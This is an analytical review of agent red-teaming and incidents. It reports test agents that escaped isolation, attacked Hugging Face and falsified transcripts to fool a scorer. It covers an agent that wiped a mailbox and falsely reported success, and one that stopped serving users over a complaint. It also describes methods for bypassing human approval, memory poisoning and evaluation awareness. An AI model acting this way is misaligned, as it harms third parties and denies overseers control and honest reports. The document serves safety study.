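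*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026), a public record of the agents' file edits, includes two complete rewrites of Ash's memory file made ten minutes apart during this attack. The attacker controlled both rewrites, and the second still gave the agent's name as "Amber". Ash later went back to its old name, but the record contains no matching rewrite of the memory file. Measurements of time to recovery should therefore include inspecting the files as well as questioning the agent.

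### Destroying a mailbox to keep a secret

Shapira also asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash did not reveal the password, but it mentioned on a public Discord channel that there was a secret. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email set-up. Shapira approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash wiped the email software's configuration on its machine and reported success. Wendler had to reinstall the software and found the email still in the online ProtonMail account.

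Ash consulted a human before taking a drastic step, but it consulted the person who had asked for the deletion instead of the owner, who would bear the loss. Its false report could have caused further harm if Wendler or another agent had relied on it.

A complaint led to a similar overreaction. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex Loftus, objected. As Loftus rejected each remedy and demanded a bigger one, Ash removed names from its memory, showed him the changes and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete its whole memory file. It also stopped answering users who had nothing to do with the dispute, so one complaint affected everyone who relied on the agent until Wendler told it to stay.

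Four of the six agents, Quinn, Ash, Flux and Jarvis, also used the same model, which gave them a possible common cause of failure. When a researcher asked Quinn about politically sensitive subjects, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Moonshot's service repeatedly cut off the answer with an "unknown error". The report documents this only for Quinn, but a task on one of these subjects might have stopped all four agents.

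### Attacks the agents resisted

The attack that looked most like a computer worm failed. A researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook, with encoded instructions for any agent that read it. Those agents were supposed to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning that a server was about to lose its data. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised the attack and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image. Huang and colleagues found that obvious errors often did less harm than subtle ones, and something similar may apply here, since Ash willingly shared a constitution that looked routine.

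Jarvis gave a researcher emails containing its owner's bank details, but refused when the same person asked it to bypass the email system and alter the stored messages. Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even after several attempts to present the request as a harmless exercise.

Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but their reasoning was weak. They asked the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, although a thief controlling that account would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation. Because both relied on the same flawed check, they would probably both have been wrong if the story had been true.

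A warning also spread between the same two agents. Mira had moved a file at Shapira's request, while Doug had refused. After they discussed the requests, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was probing their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so the protection may have ended with the conversation.

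### Why the researchers had no fixed test list

Shapira and colleagues argue that one example is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. They wanted to find failures that nobody had predicted, which a fixed list is likely to miss.

The destroyed mailbox supports the choice to let researchers improvise rather than run a fixed test. The original question was whether Ash would reveal a secret to its owner. Ash never revealed the password, so it might have passed a fixed test. The impersonation attack also depended on improvisation, because several researchers had tried and failed before someone found the weakness.

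This freedom makes the results harder to interpret. The report leaves out some of the unsuccessful attempts, so readers cannot work out how often an attack succeeds. The researchers also had no control group, although the agents could cause trouble without an attacker. During the set-up, for instance, an agent simply told to check email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly.

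The study also cannot show which model is safer, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and servers and faced different attacks. Ash appears in most of the damaging cases, but this may be because it received more attention.

All six agents used OpenClaw, which makes it hard to separate the faults of this software from those of language models in general. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some problems, such as a missing tool. They consider others more basic, because a language model receives instructions and ordinary information as the same kind of text and cannot reliably identify who is entitled to instruct it. Repeating the attacks on other agent software would help test this distinction.

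### Microsoft's taxonomy and its revision

Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested a wider range of systems but published much less about each one. In April 2025 it released a taxonomy of agent failures based on interviews with practitioners, some early experience of its own, and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) with other companies. The taxonomy included failures the team considered new, such as the impersonation of an agent, and older problems that agents make worse, such as hostile instructions hidden in outside content.

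Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) announced a second version of the taxonomy, after a year of tests on deployed systems. The new version adds seven categories and more advice on defences.

| New category | What goes wrong | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description contains hostile instructions in ordinary language | 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace |
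| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent to another goal | The first version did not separate this clearly enough from taking over an agent |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent believes it | No specific test result |
| Visual attack | Hidden or tiny text on a screen gives instructions to an agent that operates it | Agents of this type had moved from research into production |
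| Session contamination | Information planted early in a session distorts later decisions | Highly effective in tests and hard to detect |
| Tool protocol abuse | A hostile tool server gives the agent instructions or overrides trusted servers | 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025 in software for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools |
| Capability disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a human | An early step in many of the most damaging attacks |

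Microsoft's testers most consistently exploited ways to get around human approval, a weakness that was already in the first version. They sent reviewers so many requests that the reviewers stopped checking carefully, or they influenced the model's decision about when to ask for approval. They also split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Reid and colleagues' hypothetical stock agent split an action this way without an attacker directing it.

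In several tests, a message from outside led to serious results, such as stolen data or access to further systems, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. The team often combined hostile outside content with memory poisoning, which plants instructions in an agent's lasting memory. The attack had to succeed only once, because the agent carried the instructions into later sessions. The link in Ash's memory file worked in much the same way.

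Some of the recommended defences would have helped in *Agents of Chaos*. Microsoft advises companies to lock the version of any outside tool description and watch for changes, which could also apply to a shared constitution. It says agents should prove their identity cryptographically instead of by claiming a role. It also recommends that software, not the agent, decide when a human must approve an action, and that the approval request describe what the agent will actually do.

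The announcement also helps to answer the objection that Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw carelessly. The laboratory's precautions were poor, but evidently so were those of many real users. According to Microsoft, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials within a week of the software's launch.

### Published logs and published categories

The new category most relevant to cascades is trust escalation between agents, but Microsoft's announcement describes no test in which it occurred. The announcement also omits the number of systems tested, the products involved, and the number of attempts and successes. Microsoft says human approval was bypassed at "very high frequency", which could mean in nearly every system or in many attempts on a few. It also says the year's work proved some of its predictions wrong, but doesn't specify which.

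Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, publish their Discord conversations and records of what the agents did. The record of file edits covers 707 changes by three agents over 22 days. Agents of Chaos also has a public page, *Suggestions*, for proposed corrections. Each correction must include evidence from the logs, and the page has a label for claims that the logs contradict. Outsiders can therefore challenge an error such as the nine-day conversation. They could also search the logs for failed attacks that the report omits and calculate a success rate, though it would apply only to these agents and attackers.

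A pattern that Microsoft finds across many deployed products is more useful to other companies than one found on two Discord servers, provided that the testers describe it accurately. Readers have to trust that description, which comes from a company that sells AI products and security services.

A company has good reasons to keep some details private, since attackers could use a full log to break into a product that is still in use. Privacy is another concern, since the academic logs expose participants' names and some of their email addresses. But Microsoft could publish counts without naming products. To use invented numbers, it could report that its team tried to bypass human approval in 40 systems and succeeded in 31, and that the attack reached a second agent or service in 12 of those. Readers could then compare categories and see how often a successful attack spread.

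## Incident reports: tests that spread into real systems

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped from an environment without internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach real systems, whereas Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave theirs real email accounts and let strangers attack the agents. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation, concentrates on the week of the attack. One of its three investigators came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

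### Unsolvable tasks and a shared store

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

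Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents shouldn't have been able to communicate with each other, because each worked in its own container, a closed-off computing environment, without direct internet access. But they needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, and many agents used the same login for it. The store played the same role as the wholesaler's supplier database, except that OpenAI had never intended these agents to work together.

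The first notes appeared in May, during training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a message in the store asking others to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't have to break in. By 26 May, agents had combined information from the notes with a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but OpenAI doesn't report any action in response.

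Training also rewarded some of this behaviour. An agent that solved a task by exploiting its environment or using an improvised channel could receive the same reward as for an honest solution. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. By July the fault was therefore partly in the model itself, so cleaning the store could not fully fix it.

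### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

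The activity was detected, but the decision that followed was wrong. Scanning a network may look normal in a hacking test, so staff needed a rule that didn't depend on how alarming the activity seemed. The rule "Stop if isolated agents exchange messages" would have ended the run on 27 June.

The activity continued until the store failed under the load late on 4 July. Responders found the administrator-level break-in while restoring the store. They took it offline, replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July, withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the known flaws. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the importance of the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

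This repair dealt with the agents' known routes but not their reasons for looking for new ones. The unsolvable tasks remained, the research model had trained while the first message board was active, and the agents could still reach a shared store. They were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the new store came online, and later on 8 July they began leaving each other messages again, this time in folder names.

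### From the message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI had not included a check for whether they had used the intended flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their records for this.

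Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool a check that didn't exist. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, alter their own records and learn how the scorer worked. They took an interest in Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs.

On 10 July an agent found working logins for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it found a way to make one of the company's servers leak confidential data, including more credentials. Those credentials were on the board within half an hour. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

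About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used a stranger's account on an unnamed storage service. OpenAI found no wider damage to the storage service, and Modal said its own platform remained secure.

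| Date in 2026 | Step in the cascade | Dependency that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other notes | Isolation between agents depended on a store to which they could all write |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | The network barrier depended on the same store, which could fetch outside material |
| 27 June | Staff let the run continue | The decision to stop depended on people recognising an unfamiliar kind of incident |
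| 4–7 July | The store fails, and OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests | The repair depended on OpenAI having found all the important flaws |
| 10 July | Agents find and share Hugging Face logins | Account security depended on secrets that were already public |
| 11–13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems | Barriers inside the company depended on credentials that agents could obtain from the first servers they entered |

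The table lists the store as both the separation between agents and part of the separation from the internet. Counting these as two independent barriers would be a mistake, because one fault in the store could compromise both.

### How the group worked

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them joined the attack. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could be counted under several motives, and METR did not check these classifications in detail.

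Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, although it had found the Hugging Face logins itself. These objections rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human. METR found between three and six agents that considered doing so.

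Some agents became coordinators. The founder of the main board passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so removing this coordinator might not have prevented it.

Agents also took risks for the group. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles the submission. Some agents left behind small programs that reported the scorer's activity to the board. Others agreed to experiments that could ruin their own task, sometimes under pressure. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose because the agent had already seen its flag by a forbidden route.

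The agents often coordinated poorly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied. Another accidentally posted under another agent's name, which triggered an unwanted action. Several agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Failures can therefore cascade within a group of agents even while the group is attacking someone else.

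### Detection and recovery

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Because these agents stopped, it is impossible to say how far the attack would otherwise have gone. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

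Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems, and about five and a half hours later its staff began stopping the runs. The following day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two incidents were connected.

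Detection came almost eight days after agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and 22 days after the alert that staff had investigated and set aside. A red team that reports a time to detection should therefore also report how long somebody took to act on the first correct warning.

The cleanup showed how long the effects of a fault can last. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI thought it had shut down every run involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

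OpenAI has since added barriers that are meant to work independently, and it monitors more of its models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, unless someone had dismissed the scanning as normal for a hacking test.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in public products cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after studying the incident, so a fair test would use a kind of unauthorised coordination that the monitor's developers had not seen.

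### What the outside investigators could examine

The three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public.

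Outside evidence is strongest for the middle of the cascade, where METR could follow messages from one agent to the next. METR saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account for the origins in May, the decision of 27 June and the cleanup. METR did not see that account before publication and was not asked to verify it.

OpenAI estimated that the 285 or so transcripts available on the investigators' second visit contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators questioned whether the evidence was complete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and linked 99 of them to agents in the new set. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

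Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all this material in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious code change an innocent description. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. Anderson's advice to use a monitor from another model family would apply to investigators too.

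Some transcripts had also been falsified. Agents had developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, or to change the output. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it found were small tests, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to notice. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that these alterations had succeeded.

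### Differences between the two accounts

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but METR guesses that a scoring model would have read transcripts like the ones it received. It is therefore unclear whether altered records reached the graders or monitors. A monitor that reads a falsified record can assess it correctly and still be wrong about what happened.

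The accounts also emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find solutions online. METR thinks most were trying to understand the scorer. Its automated analysis classified this as the main motive for about 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, compared with about 30% for finding solutions or other agents' records. The categories overlap, and the figures come from the same model whose judgement METR distrusted. Still, hiding the answers would not have removed the motive METR considers more important.

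If OpenAI had told the agents how it would score them, they might not have interfered with Hugging Face, but they could have cheated immediately by submitting the flags they had calculated. Removing the impossible tasks would have been better because it would have reduced the pressure to do either.

### Criticism of the investigation's terms

Critics argue that these terms meant the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, supplied the records and could remove information from the report. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, or repeat the incident under different conditions. Their access to future incidents also depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Some critics want AI companies to accept uninvited investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air accidents.

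METR had acknowledged part of this problem in the report. It wrote that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its judgements during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions on the questions it had examined. It also praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and providing more data, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions METR identified.

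This answer is candid, but it supports the critics' main point. A company doesn't have to delete a sentence if investigators have already softened it to protect their access. The concern applies more to the report's tone and to questions that nobody asked than to the number of messages or the order of events, which METR could check against records.

### A second case, and possible common causes

On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised behaviour by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 during cybersecurity tests. According to Anderson, the model pressed the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The public internet linked these runs, much as the package store had linked runs at OpenAI.

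Similar failures in several companies' tests may come from a shared supplier. If developers buy the same test environment, one configuration mistake can affect all of them. ExploitGym's impossible tasks could likewise cause trouble for anyone who uses the benchmark. But in these two cases, the models came from different developers and different organisations ran the tests, so the similarity between the cases is weak evidence for a common supplier.

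The developers' training methods may be another shared cause. OpenAI believes that its models learned to use improvised channels partly because it had trained them to collaborate through an official one. Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably uses similar training, but says this needs confirmation. Testers could check which explanation is more likely by running both companies' models in two environments from different suppliers. If the behaviour appeared in only one environment, whichever model was running, the supplier would be the more likely cause. If one model showed the behaviour in both environments, the more likely cause would be how that model was trained.

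In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The group divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate agents. The campaign shows how people can misuse a group of agents, but it did not begin as a test.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses all three cases to support his claim that a group can lack its members' safety properties. For example, two agents could each obey an order to shut down but also restart any other agent they find switched off. Each would pass a shutdown test alone, but together they would keep running unless somebody stopped both at once.

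It is harder to establish whether the incidents show the same thing. Anderson published his essay on the same day as the OpenAI and METR reports, which support some of his claims better than others.

They support his claim that groups can have abilities that their members lack. One agent could find a login, another could discover how to use it, and hundreds more could build on the result. The programs that watched the scorer needed other agents to receive their reports. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar skill, working alone, would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones. It is less sure how much the collaboration helped overall, since the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer.

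The evidence that the group made its members behave worse is weaker. Agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, but Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also confirms in its account of its training runs that some agents had attacked their environment before any board existed. The 90% participation rate therefore applies to a selected group. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

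An experiment could separate selection from influence. Researchers would give agents the same unsolvable tasks in a properly sealed copy of the environment. They would randomly assign each agent to work alone, to work with an empty message board, or to work with a board that already contained plans for an attack. If agents given the board with plans attacked simulated outside systems much more often than those working alone, the messages would have caused the difference. A fourth group, given messages urging agents to alert a human, would show whether good behaviour can spread in the same way.

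Anderson also argues that monitoring each agent separately can fail for a group. GTG-1002 is a good example, because its individual tasks looked harmless. The Hugging Face attack is a poor example, because many agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI says its review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. Monitoring failed there mainly because no such system was in use during the tests.

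His most speculative claim is that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. He reasons that agents with ambitious goals need more help, and that groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. As an example, he says OpenAI unknowingly cleared the first message board and agents later built another. OpenAI's report corrects this account. Responders had noticed a board on 27 June, although their leaders missed its significance. The report also suggests that the habit of building boards persisted in the model's training, so agents could have built the second board even if no group had survived the loss of the first.

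Anderson himself calls the evidence for this claim mixed. In May, agents were trying to get a missing file. In July, they took over another company's servers to try to pass a test. Their methods had become far more ambitious, but there is little sign that their goals had.

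## What a red-team result says about failure at scale

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with tens of thousands of agents. A trial with ten agents might have ended without any messages between them, and OpenAI could have taken that as a good sign. Most published tests of groups of agents are closer to that size, so a company that relies on these tests needs to know how much a clean result rules out.

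### Rare failures

Suppose that a red team runs a system 300 times and sees no harmful cascade. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At any higher rate, the team would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In general, n clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about

3/n,

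so 300 clean runs support a bound of 1%. A risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean runs. If each run of the whole system cost £5 in model fees, the test would cost £150,000.

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing whole AI systems, gives the exact bound as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), where c is the confidence level. For 20 clean runs at 95% confidence, the exact bound is 14%, while the approximation gives 15%.

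Tests of single models have the same difficulty, although they take far fewer resources to run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. If a model gave no harmful answers to that set, the result would support an upper bound of 0.14% on its failure rate. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would show no failures on a set of 313 about 73% of the time.

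A low upper bound on the rate of harmful cascades can still allow a lot of harm. If a company handles 50,000 orders a year, a bound of 1% per order would still allow up to 500 harmful cascades a year.

A run also counts as clean only if the red team would have noticed a failure. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial reports a side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects, how many patients took part and for how long. If a red team's monitoring misses a fifth of failures, 300 runs without an alarm support an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate. If it misses four fifths, the bound is 5%. Ten-day runs also provide no direct evidence about failures that take a month to develop.

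Forecasting may reduce the number of runs needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number of queries a model will receive in use. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling real ones, so a developer would ideally draw them from past use or a small public trial.

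### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Red teams rarely have 300 different tests. They might write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. Runs of the same scenario share a planted error, a starting stock and the wording of the messages, so they tend to end alike. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs per scenario, n runs provide about as much information as

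n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 runs in groups of 30, with ρ = 0.5, this gives

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19.

The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 14%, using the exact formula.

Further repeats would hardly help. With ρ at 0.5, ten scenarios can never be worth more than 20 independent runs, however many times the team repeats each one. If the team instead ran 100 scenarios three times each, with the same correlation, the 300 runs would be equivalent to 150 independent runs and support a bound of 2%. Writing new scenarios takes more work than repeating existing ones, but it is usually the better use of a budget.

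If the team finds no failures, it cannot estimate ρ. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) reports on 2,424 young children who received an average of 4.2 dental treatments each. None had an adverse event related to the treatment, so there was no way to estimate how strongly repeated reactions in the same child were correlated. The paper instead gives the upper bound for three possible correlations: 0.035% for 0, 0.092% for 0.5 and 0.148% for 1. A red team could do the same. For its 300 runs in ten scenarios, the three bounds would be 1%, 14% and 26%.

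Safeguards can also miss the same faults, like the three reviewers with a shared blind spot. If a team tests two safeguards separately and finds that each misses 10% of faults, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, according to the bounds in *R-BED*.

### More agents and more contacts

Deployment can also change the system itself by connecting each agent to more of the others. Suppose that an agent accepts a bad instruction from a contact with probability 0.02. If each agent has 10 contacts in the test, the reproduction number is

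R = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

With 100 contacts in deployment, it is

R = 0.02 × 100 = 2.

The agents are equally cautious in the small test and the large system. In the small test, the first agent would pass the instruction to nobody in about 82% of runs, and the remaining cascades would soon die out. In the large system, about four in five cascades would keep spreading until few new agents were left to reach.

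A red team should therefore report how often agents accepted the fault per contact, as well as whether the fault died out. If each deployed agent will have k contacts, R stays below 1 only if the acceptance rate is below 1/k. By the 3/n rule, a team can support that claim with about 3k independent contacts and no acceptances, or about 300 if each agent will have 100 contacts. The team can test one agent at a time with varied messages and senders, so it doesn't need to build a large system.

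The small test alone would provide too little data to tell whether the fault would spread in the large system. Twenty runs would expose the first agent's contacts to the instruction 200 times, and they would accept it about four times. Even if all 200 exposures were independent, the true acceptance rate could reasonably lie anywhere between 0.7% and 4.5%, so R in the large system could be anywhere between 0.7 and 4.5.

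Multiplying by the number of contacts also assumes that the acceptance rate stays the same. An agent that receives the same claim from several colleagues may be more likely to accept it, while an agent with 100 contacts may ignore most of its messages. Reid and colleagues suggest increasing the number of agents in a simulation to look for tipping points. Before extrapolating to 100 agents, a team could test groups of 10, 20 and 40 and check whether the acceptance rate changes.

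Some failures come from heavy load rather than from spread through contacts. The job queue in Anthropic's experiment failed because too many requests arrived at once, so a test would have to reproduce that load to find the problem.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use and measures something relevant. Reid and colleagues call an assessment valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. A test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. They adapt five types of validity from earlier work on measurement, and the table applies each to the invented wholesaler.

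| Type of validity | Question | How the wholesaler's test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | None of the planted faults involves one agent misunderstanding another's accurate message |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard or real outcomes? | Nobody has compared the simulated rate of wrong orders with the company's records |
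| Construct | Does the measurement capture what matters? | Fan-out gives more weight to three slightly late payments than to one large payment to a fraudster |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | The simulation has no warehouse workers |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong? | The company stops asking the clerk to approve large payments |

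Running the simulation more times would not solve any of these problems. Even 30,000 runs, for example, would still leave out the warehouse workers.

Reid and colleagues regard simulation as the main way to test groups of agents before deployment, but warn that several common simplifications can hide failures. A test that gives agents only a few tools can't show whether they would choose the wrong one from a longer list, and a test with only neatly formatted inputs can't show how they would handle a badly scanned invoice. Short runs may end before agents have adapted to one another.

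Adding detail to a simulation helps only up to a point. A complex simulation may resemble real businesses in general but be hard to match to a particular one, because the team has to set hundreds of values, such as how often each supplier delivers late. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with other evidence, including records of real use.

### Agents that recognise a test

A realistic simulation may still mislead if the agents can tell it is a simulation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores do not show whether a model considers the question without being asked, or whether it acts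 on the answer.

To make its tests harder for models to recognise, AISI closely imitated a coding assistant working inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). On ordinary tasks, models could barely distinguish the imitation from real use, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still tended to identify it as a test because the task itself was unusual.

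This may be less of a problem for tests of ordinary cascades, because businesses do receive badly formatted price lists and forged emails. Souly and colleagues point out that if a task looks equally suspicious in real use, a model will have the same reason for caution there, so the test can still represent its behaviour.

Red teams can't rely on agents to say when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

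Examining a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signals separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. The results are compatible because it is easier to find an average difference between two sets of prompts than to tell whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test.

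Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with tests. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects in 2026 when they made similar edits to the reasoning of openly available models. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a red team can't apply a standard correction to its results.

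*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so partly to understand or deceive the test's scorer, so in that case recognising the test made the test more dangerous.

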